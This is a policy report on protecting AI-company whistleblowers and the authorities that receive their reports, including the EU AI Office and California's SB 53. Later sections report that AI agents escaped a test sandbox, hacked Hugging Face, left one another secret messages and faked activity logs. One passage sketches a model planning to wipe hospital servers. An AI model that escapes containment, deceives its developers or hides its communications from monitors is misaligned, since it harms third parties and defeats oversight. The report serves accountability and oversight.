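2. To file a report, an employee connects through a network that hides internet addresses and uses one of the keys. The holders can see that it belongs to a registered person but not to whom.
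3. Software splits the report and the reporter's identity into coded pieces, one for each holder. Only a majority of the holders, working together, could put them back together.
4. The reporter chooses a threshold, the smallest number of matching reports, including their own, that must go out together.
5. The holders compare reports without reading them. When enough of them match, the system sends the full texts and the reporters' names to an authority chosen in advance.

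Suppose three employees file matching reports with thresholds of two, three and four. The system releases none of them, because no group among the three is large enough to meet all its members' thresholds. If a fourth employee files with a threshold of two, the system releases all four together. Callisto's fixed threshold of two may be enough for someone accusing a fellow student, but Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer or government might want a threshold of 50.

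The timing of a report could also reveal who wrote it, for example if it arrived an hour after a tense meeting. The holders therefore use another form of garbling, which is to file fake reports at random times. Outsiders can't distinguish these reports from real ones.

Any escrow is vulnerable to a guilty person who files a false report against himself to find out whether other reports exist. The system discourages this by tying every report to a real identity. A false report can uncover other reports only if it is released with them, and the authority would then learn who filed it. That should deter a manager, but perhaps not a loyal subordinate, who could claim to have believed the report.

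Arun and colleagues built a working prototype and proved mathematically that the design provides its stated guarantees if most holders are honest. The proof doesn't cover what happens after release. If the company learns that two of the five people on the engineer's team reported, it will see a 40% chance that any one of them did, compared with 20% if there had been only one reporter. Reporters in an escrow share the risk, but they may be easier to identify than a lone reporter once their reports are released.

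### What happens while a report waits

A report in an escrow may stay there forever. Suppose each of the engineer's four colleagues has a 30% chance of noticing the change and, if they notice it, a 50% chance of filing. Each then has a 15% chance of filing, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. If the engineer sets the threshold at two, the report is slightly more likely than not to remain sealed. With a threshold of three, the chance of release falls to 11%.

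The Bangladesh survey found a similar problem. In the 2022 draft, if one worker on a team had reported physical harassment, the chance that a teammate had too was only 13.5%. An escrow that held each report until a second one of the same kind arrived would have missed most of those cases. The chance was higher for sexual harassment and threats, so the problem depends on what people are reporting.

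For AI, the delay matters more than the number of missed cases. A matching report about an altered test might arrive a year after the company released the model. In a cryptographic escrow, the holders can't read the reports, so they can't tell an urgent warning of an attack planned for midnight from a complaint about missing paperwork.

An escrow for AI workers would therefore have to ask about timing before it accepted a report. It should direct anyone who says that people could be seriously harmed soon straight to a hotline whose staff can read the report and act. Others could set a date when the escrow would ask them whether to send the report alone, wait longer or withdraw it. That date should leave a regulator enough time to act before the AI model is released.

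Matching reports is also harder than in assault cases, where two victims can name the same attacker. One team member might describe a changed score, while another reports pressure to approve the model. The escrow could ask both people to name the model and the test, and match on those instead of on the accusation.

Anyone who receives matching reports should be careful about treating their number as evidence. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) analyses what happens when several people might accuse the same person and conviction brings a heavy punishment. In the model, a potential abuser then has reason to avoid having several victims, yet each victim wants to report only if others will. People's reports depend so much on what they expect others to do that the reports provide almost no information about whether a crime took place.

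This worry is less serious for the altered test. Several colleagues could have seen the same event, whereas victims of abuse may each know only what happened to them. But the team could still agree to file together because of a grudge against a manager.

### Hiding a report among routine work

A regulator can protect a reporter with much simpler tools than cryptography. These tools all make the regulator's response to a report look like its routine work.

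Routine inspections have to begin before the first report arrives. If a regulator that has never visited a developer announces a "random" inspection two weeks after the engineer's call, the company will know that someone reported it. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, suggests that random audits might encourage people to come forward by giving them deniability and by making it more likely that someone will listen. The second effect would matter at AI companies, where many insiders doubt that anyone would act on a report.

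If the regulator already visits every quarter, it can save its questions about the altered test for the next visit. The company would then learn nothing from the inspectors' arrival, as in the last row of the inspection table. But the regulator might wait up to three months, and a fixed date gives the company time to tidy its files. Visits on random dates don't give the company that notice, but the inspectors' arrival then reveals a little more. Nuclear inspectors also weigh speed against secrecy when they choose between inspecting a plant and questioning its operator.

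Once on site, inspectors should interview the whole team, asking everyone the same core questions and giving each person the same amount of time. The engineer who made the report can then repeat the facts in answer to an ordinary question, and the regulator can follow them up without relying on the original report. If inspectors spend two hours with the engineer and 20 minutes with each colleague, the interviews will do more harm than good by pointing to the engineer as the source. The company's lawyers should stay out of the room, or the engineer may say nothing.

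The regulator needs to take as much care with its letters as with its visits. A rewritten summary protects the reporter by leaving out details few people could have known and turning accusations into requests for records. The examples below are invented.

| What the engineer reported | Who could know it | What the regulator could write |
|---|---|---|
| The score was 62 before somebody changed it to 41. | The five team members | Please show that the published scores match the original logs. |
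| Somebody edited the file on the evening after the release meeting. | People who were at the meeting or had opened the file's history | Please supply the edit history of every test file. |
| My manager told me to stop asking about it. | The engineer and the manager | Nothing |

Each change makes the regulator's investigation harder. A company that receives the general request can hide the relevant records among thousands of pages, and leaving out the manager's remark might remove the best evidence of intent. The regulator should keep the original report for its own investigators and share only the summary with anyone else. It should also not send the company a copy of any document the engineer supplied, because the company may have given each employee a slightly different version to trace leaks.

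None of this helps if the company sees the engineer contact the regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution for a more extreme case, in which a state wants to hide that it is breaking an agreement on AI and could watch its researchers and block or alter their messages. The agreement would require the state to send relevant employees periodically to a building that the inspectors control, perhaps a short walk from the employees' offices. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the length of a visit wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

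During the visit, employees could check what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. Both sides would agree beforehand on the questions inspectors may ask, and employees could describe a violation but not hand over models, data or code. If the employer sent impostors or left out the people who knew most, the employees who did come could say so.

A national regulator could use the same idea on a smaller scale. If everyone who works on dangerous-capability tests had a private 30-minute conversation with an inspector each quarter, the engineer could make the report then, without a suspicious phone call or a trip across town. Companies would object to the lost time and the risk to their secrets, though agreed limits on the questions would reduce that risk. Sending all staff would be impractical for some suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that a large chipmaker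 or cloud company can have around 100,000 employees, and suggest sending mainly those with the most relevant knowledge.

The visits hide who spoke to an inspector but not who knew about the altered test. If 200 people attend and the inspector then asks the company only about that test, the company can still narrow the suspects to the five people who knew about it. The regulator would have to combine the visits with broad requests for records.

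Baker and colleagues also doubt that such visits would work if an employer involved only a few loyal people in a violation. They list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's first Gemini models, but think these numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the work. If AI systems did most of the testing and the engineer's team shrank from five people to two, the employer in the earlier example of random inspections would see an 18% chance that any given team member made the report, instead of 7%.

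## Reporting to the European AI Office

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU). It supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, calls these companies providers and sets their duties.

A competent authority must have the remit to receive a report and the power to act on it. In practice, it also needs enough expertise to understand the report and a duty to respond, or the report may not lead to any action. The table shows whether the Office meets each of these four requirements.

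| Requirement | What it means | Does the AI Office meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The law puts the subject of the report within its responsibilities. | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act by providers of general-purpose models, and for some AI systems |
| Power | It can obtain evidence and make a company change what it does. | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Expertise | Its staff, or experts it can call on, can judge the evidence. | Partly, because the team is small |
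| Duty to respond | Someone can hold it to account if it ignores a report. | Only weakly, because its deadlines are promises |

### One whistleblower tool and two complaint channels

The Office opened its whistleblower tool in November 2025. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the tool's policies, called it the first in the world dedicated to AI. People with a professional connection to a provider can use the tool. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, mentions employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies.

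Whistleblowers can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, including its rules on general-purpose models, and harmful practices that could affect health, safety, fundamental rights or public trust, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank. The European Commission accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, with supporting documents. Whistleblowers can follow progress and answer questions through an anonymous inbox.

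The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its remit, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The same timetable applies whether the report concerns a missing document or a model that might imminently attack a hospital, so the tool is not enough on its own in an emergency.

The Commission has published no figures on how many reports the tool has received or what came of them.

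The Office runs a separate complaints tool. Anyone can use it, but only to complain about AI systems, which are products built on models, such as chatbots. The European Commission requires complainants to give their names and excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of model providers.

A third channel does cover those articles, but only for companies that build products on another company's model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that these complainants must also give their names. The Commission keeps their personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the company they complain about can access the file to defend itself. An engineer who chose the complaints tool by mistake could therefore reveal their name in a report the tool doesn't accept.

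### Legal protection since August 2026

The European Union's *Article 87 Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), a single sentence in the AI Act, applies the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Each member state has to implement the Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), through its own national law.

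This protection took effect after the tool launched. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the Act had no legal protection against retaliation until 2 August 2026. However, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025), the Directive might already cover some AI reports on subjects such as product safety or privacy.

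*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The EU explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change Article 87 or the Act's general starting date, so whistleblower protection began on 2 August as planned. Someone who reports a breach of the postponed rules today may be describing conduct that is still legal, but the duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

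The Directive's protection is broad:

- Reporters need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true. They can report breaches that have yet to happen but are very likely, and conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally breaking it.
- They may go straight to an authority without telling their employer.
- They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive doesn't excuse a separate crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account to get the evidence.
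- If the employer dismisses or demotes them, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had another good reason.
- An anonymous reporter whose identity later comes out has the same protection.

The presumption would help the engineer more than any other item on this list. An employer can nearly always find some fault in an employee's work, and without the presumption the engineer would have to prove that the fault was a pretext.

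### Do the Directive's deadlines bind the Office?

The Directive also sets out how authorities must treat a report, but the duties in the table do not directly bind the AI Office. The Directive is addressed to the member states and defines a competent authority as a national one, while the AI Office is an EU body. According to AIWI, the Office has voluntarily committed to the same confidentiality standards.

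| Duty | What national authorities must do | What the AI Office has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Within seven days, unless the reporter objects or a reply could expose them | Within seven working days |
| Send it to the right place | Forward it securely within a reasonable time, and tell the reporter without delay | Say within 14 working days whether it is competent, and refer other cases to national channels |
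| Give feedback | Within three months, or six if justified | Within three months, or six in exceptional cases |
| Protect the reporter's identity | Limit it to authorised staff, unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure | Three dedicated staff receive reports and need consent to share identifying details with third parties |

The confidentiality rule requires national authorities to protect the reporter's name and any other detail from which someone could work out who made the report. In a team of five, that might include the evening when someone changed a test result.

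The main exception to confidentiality is that the law may require an authority to disclose the reporter's identity in an investigation or court case, for instance so that an accused company can defend itself. The authority must first tell the reporter and explain its reasons in writing, unless doing so would jeopardise the case. This warning gives the reporter time to find a lawyer or prepare for the employer's reaction.

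The Directive still protects people who report to an EU body from retaliation, on the same terms as those who report to a national authority. The law therefore places stricter limits on the engineer's employer than on the Office.

If the Office misses a deadline, a reporter who is an EU citizen or resident can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies but cannot order them to act. The Directive also protects someone who goes public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. The American intelligence procedure has no such consequence for silence. It is less clear that the Directive's protection applies when the silent authority is the AI Office, because the clause refers to the deadline for national authorities, so the engineer should get legal advice before relying on it.

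### What the Office can do with a report

The Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They form a rough sequence:

1. It can demand documents and information from the provider.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider has to give them access.
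3. It can tell the provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine a provider that breaks the rules, refuses access or gives misleading answers.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

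The July amendment gave the Office stronger powers over some AI systems, including most systems that a company builds on its own model. The Office can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. It can also order the company to keep data, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover if the company refuses to cooperate. For the same company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that is about €2.7 million a day.

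The altered test concerns a model, so these stronger powers may not apply, which matters most for preserving evidence. The Act's articles on models do not expressly empower the Office to order a company to keep its records, so the Office would have to demand copies before anyone deleted them. If the Office were already investigating the company's chatbot for breaking a rule on AI systems, it could seize related records during an inspection, but it should not invent such a case to obtain the test log.

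The Office used its powers quickly. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for dangers large enough to affect the whole EU, had to answer extra questions about how they evaluate models and reduce those risks. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, whether these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

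These requests can also help hide a reporter's identity, because a company that has already answered two rounds of safety questions has less reason to suspect that one of its staff prompted a third.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

A concern can also reach the Office through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it on general-purpose models. Under the European Union's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024), the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's systemic-risk category.

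An alert must identify a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. After informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to.

The panel does not have to claim that anyone broke the law, so an alert could cover a danger that no rule forbids. Because the alert would come from the panel, the Office could investigate without learning that an employee was the original source.

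But an employee who tells a panel member about an unreleased model takes a legal risk. The Directive protects reports to national authorities and to "relevant institutions, bodies, offices or agencies of the Union". A court might not treat a private conversation with a scientist who sits on the panel as such a report. The alert's description of the facts could also identify the employee. The employee would be safer using the whistleblower tool and letting the Office consult the panel, with identifying details removed.

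### The altered test in Paris and in San Francisco

Suppose the engineer works in the developer's Paris office under a French contract, and the company already sells the model in the EU. The model's score is 62 in the test log but 41 in the release documents. Developers of the most advanced models have to evaluate them and assess their risks, so deliberately falsifying a score could breach the AI Act, though genuinely correcting one would not. The engineer doesn't have to know which happened, because reasonable grounds for suspicion are enough.

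The engineer files an anonymous report from a personal device, away from the company's network. The report includes the names of the model and the test, both scores and the place where the company keeps the file's history. The engineer attaches the log page that shows the original score but leaves out the dangerous answers, which the Office doesn't need in order to start. The engineer must keep the login details for the inbox.

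The Office confirms that the matter falls within its remit and asks through the inbox how soon the company deletes old versions. It then asks several developers for their original test results, published scores and edit histories. If this developer's original result differs from its published score and it has no record from the time explaining why, the Office can ask for an explanation or have experts evaluate the model. If the company dismisses the engineer in the meantime, it has to prove to a French court that it had another reason for the dismissal.

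According to AIWI, an engineer doing the same job in San Francisco could also use the tool. The Office makes the same promises of confidentiality to people outside the EU. It could also make the same inquiries, because its powers depend on where the company offers the model, not where the reporter works. But the Directive would not protect an engineer whose employment contract is under Californian law.

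American law also leaves gaps in protection. California's AI whistleblower law does not list the European AI Office among the recipients of protected reports. The Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures to American officials, but not to EU officials. AIWI notes that an American whistleblower might get protection from the SEC if the information shows that the company misled its shareholders, but this would require a separate procedure.

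The Californian engineer should therefore see a lawyer first. The engineer could report to an American authority that the law does cover, then tell the AI Office in general terms which records to request. This might give the engineer some legal protection while still using the Office's power over the model. Sending the log directly to the AI Office would give it better evidence, but would leave the engineer, who works in a team of five, relying almost entirely on anonymity for protection.

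### Objections about reach, staffing and trust

Most frontier developers are American companies, and their test records are mostly in the United States. The Office's inspectors can enter premises only in the EU, so they could not seize a server in San Francisco. They may not need to, because a developer that refuses to hand over records risks a large fine and losing access to the European market. That threat is weaker against a company that has few European customers or is willing to leave the market.

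The AI Office's authority is less certain over models that a company never releases. The Act's duties apply to models that providers place on the EU market, and one of its recitals suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may not count as placed on the market. The Commission has still questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents, including one that began inside OpenAI's own test environment, so it is willing to ask about what happens before a release. It is less clear whether the Commission could compel an answer about a model that no customer will ever use. An engineer worried about such a model should report the concern anyway, but should not assume that the Directive's protection applies.

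Whistleblower protection also covers fewer people than the tool does. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU, so under the Directive many of its staff are in much the same position as the engineer in San Francisco.

Staffing is a more immediate problem. Shortly before the new powers took effect, Stan estimated that the unit that would use them had 36 people. For comparison, METR has six people working inside Anthropic alone. Three people receive the whistleblower reports, which is probably enough because, with the reading times and error rates assumed earlier for triage, three full-time staff could read 1,000 reports and follow up the flagged ones in about four weeks. A shortage is more likely when a report needs an expert to spend several weeks examining a model while other investigations wait.

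Under the July amendment, the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is subject to the EU's normal budget process, and the amendment sets no number. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can bring in outside experts, which should help with individual cases. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the EU still needs more capacity to verify what developers say about themselves. Without that capacity, the Office might respond to the engineer's report by asking the company for its score and accepting the reply.

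The Office may take longer to earn insiders' trust than to hire staff. Those who answered AIWI's 2025 survey had little faith in government, and AIWI says it cannot verify how well the Office's confidentiality protections work in practice. The complaints tool runs on software from a commercial supplier, EQS Group, and the whistleblower tool uses the same web domain, so a reporter's anonymity probably depends partly on what that supplier records.

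The anonymous inbox means reporters have to take less on faith, but it doesn't reassure them that anyone will act. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly totals of reports, investigations and outcomes where they have them, but it doesn't require this of the AI Office. The Office could reassure reporters by publishing the same totals for its own tool. It should not break them down by company while numbers are small, because a developer that saw one report against its name would start looking for the person who made it.

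## Reporting AI dangers to authorities in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the European AI Office and no comprehensive federal law on AI, so a worker has to find a state or federal body whose responsibilities cover the problem. The choice depends mainly on whether the report concerns a violation of the law or a danger that no law prohibits.

The engineer's company would probably break California law if it changed the score from 62 to 41 and published the lower figure to make the model look safe. Suppose instead that it published the true score, admitted that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and released the model anyway with weak safeguards, as its own safety rules allowed. The public would be in the same danger, but the company may have broken no law. American workers have less protection when they report the second case, and the authorities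 have less power to act on it.

### Whom California protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Many of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million.

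SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer, who runs dangerous-capability tests, very probably qualifies, but a colleague in marketing who overhears a conversation about the score does not. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised these amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

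A covered employee needs only reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has breached SB 53, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or by not following its own published safety framework.

Outsiders can spot some breaches themselves. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). An altered score is much harder to detect from outside. It would also be a breach only if the published figure was misleading, because SB 53 exempts statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

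Employees can report the first kind of problem, a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A chatbot whose medical advice kills hundreds of people in separate incidents falls outside this definition.

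California's SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to any federal authority and to certain people inside the company. It does not list the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) as a recipient, although companies file their incident reports there. Employees not covered by SB 53 can rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which protects them when they report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency.

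| Who reports, and to whom | A breach of SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee, to the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected | Protected |
| Covered employee, to Cal OES | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not expressly protected |
| Any other employee, to a government agency | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected by either law |
| Contractor | Generally not protected | Not protected by either law |

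To win a retaliation case, a covered employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish them. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. This is a little harder for the employee than the European rule, under which the court presumes retaliation. But a California judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other covered employees from reporting.

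### Where an employee's report can go

A covered employee can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The attorney general must refer calls to the appropriate authority. Both must keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential "during the initial review", according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to acknowledge, investigate or reply to a report.

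SB 53 allows the attorney general or Cal OES to send employees' reports and reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. This matters because an attorney general's office may have nobody who can read a test log, while a federal laboratory might have someone who can. But the clause does not require officials to forward reports, and no official is accountable for failing to do so.

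Before passing a report on, officials must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not mention the reporter's identity. The yearly summary by California's attorney general, however, must not compromise the confidentiality of a covered employee. Careful officials would remove identifying details in both cases, but the engineer should ask for this at the start. Otherwise, the report might reach a legislator's staff still showing which evening the edit was made, which would narrow the source to a team of five.

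SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so neither a journalist nor the company can obtain one through an ordinary records request. The exemption doesn't stop a court from ordering disclosure. A federal agency that receives a copy would instead apply the Freedom of Information Act and its exemptions.

From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of employees' reports, and Cal OES must do the same for incidents. Until the first summaries appear, outsiders have little way of knowing whether any employee has used the law.

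### The emergency office's portal

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Large developers also use the portal to send periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

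The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, and three of the four types of incident require harm that has already happened. The model in the hospital example broke into the network in the evening and planned to wipe the servers at midnight. SB 53 would not require the company to alert anyone before then if no patient had yet been harmed, the damage so far was small and the model had not deceived its developer.

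The portal also suits past events better than future dangers. Under SB 53, it must collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. An engineer worried about a release in 13 weeks has no date to enter. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so it could legally review a company's routine filing before an insider's urgent warning, or never read the warning.

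Cal OES could correct much of this in how it runs the system. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published in November 2026, advised California on putting SB 53 into practice. It lists the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years, and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. More reporting makes triage harder. Cal OES could start by sorting incident reports by severity and urgency instead of by who sent them. One of the paper's writers has since joined Cal OES, which should help the advice reach the people who need it.

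### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

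The table compares the attack with the four types of critical safety incident.

| Type of incident | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or theft or alteration of them, causing death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The damage was far too small. |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt. |
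| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

An incident must meet several conditions to count as the fourth type. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) went through these conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The condition about tests was arguably met too, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the last condition was the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

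KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the stricter view that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording favours Arnold and Llerena, because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. In late August, after the hearing, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported more evidence of deception, including that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes the first condition much easier to meet but leaves the question of catastrophic risk open. Cal OES told Mission Local that companies do not have to report every security breach under SB 53.

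An OpenAI employee's legal basis for reporting the attack could have been stronger than the company's duty to report it. The company's duty depends mostly on harm that has already happened, while a covered employee may report a risk. Someone who had watched agents break into another company's servers could reasonably believe that a similar attack might one day cause $1 billion in damage. The employee would have needed to tell the attorney general or a federal authority, because SB 53 doesn't expressly protect reports to Cal OES about a danger alone.

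In this case the victim noticed the attack and OpenAI chose to explain it. KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents soon afterwards. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not require the companies to report these incidents either.

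### The attorney general's subpoena and lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in a San Francisco court. He did not need an incident report under SB 53 to act.

The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory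 had identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Part of the case rests on public nuisance, an old area of law that covers conduct endangering the health, safety or property of a whole community. Conduct can be a nuisance even if the defendant broke no specific rule about its product. Under SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general can seek only a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, and cannot use the Act to stop a release. The legislature had cut the maximum from $10 million. The European AI Office can impose far larger fines.

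If the court accepts the nuisance claim, the attorney general will be able to act on dangers that break no AI rule, including those that employees report. The engineer in the second version of the altered test could then report through a protected route to someone with the power to act. But the claim is untested against an AI developer's internal testing, and a final judgment could take years, while the engineer's model is due for release in weeks.

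### Proposals to change the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for AI companies to be required to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI, which had opposed California's earlier AI safety bill, asked the state to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs also proposed a duty to notify affected organisations promptly and in writing (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

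OpenAI's motives attracted some suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warning that the cost of monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals. Kimura also thought that such safeguards might be necessary. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, who often criticizes OpenAI, welcomed the specific request.

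The request would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would hardly apply to the altered test, because that involves no attack on anyone, and it would probably also exclude a model that sabotaged its developer's own safety research. Arnold and Llerena want a broader requirement, under which developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. They argue that the present conditions for reporting are backwards, because officials often need the information in a report to decide whether an incident showed deception or an increased risk.

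They also want authorities to have investigative powers, because a date and a short description of the attack wouldn't answer most of the authorities' questions. They suggest that companies report less urgent incidents periodically to limit the burden. They add that the EU's AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with other countries under suitable agreements, so a worker's report in Paris could one day help an American regulator.

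Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 as a narrow law that bases its rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the attack steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Both arguments support caution about controls on how companies build models, but they are weaker objections to a duty to report what happened to an authority in confidence. Such reports would help the authority separate the hype from the facts.

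California legislators introduced several AI bills on 7 December 2026, including AB 1 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee and had questioned whether anyone was complying with SB 53. AB 1 is still early in the legislative process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports it and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

### New York and Illinois

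New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Arnold and Llerena, both define the term in the same way as California, so the same doubts about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies apply under all three laws. New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but only for incidents that meet the definition. Arnold and Llerena also criticise limits in some state laws on sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI. These limits could leave a warning about national security with a state agency that has no power to deal with it.

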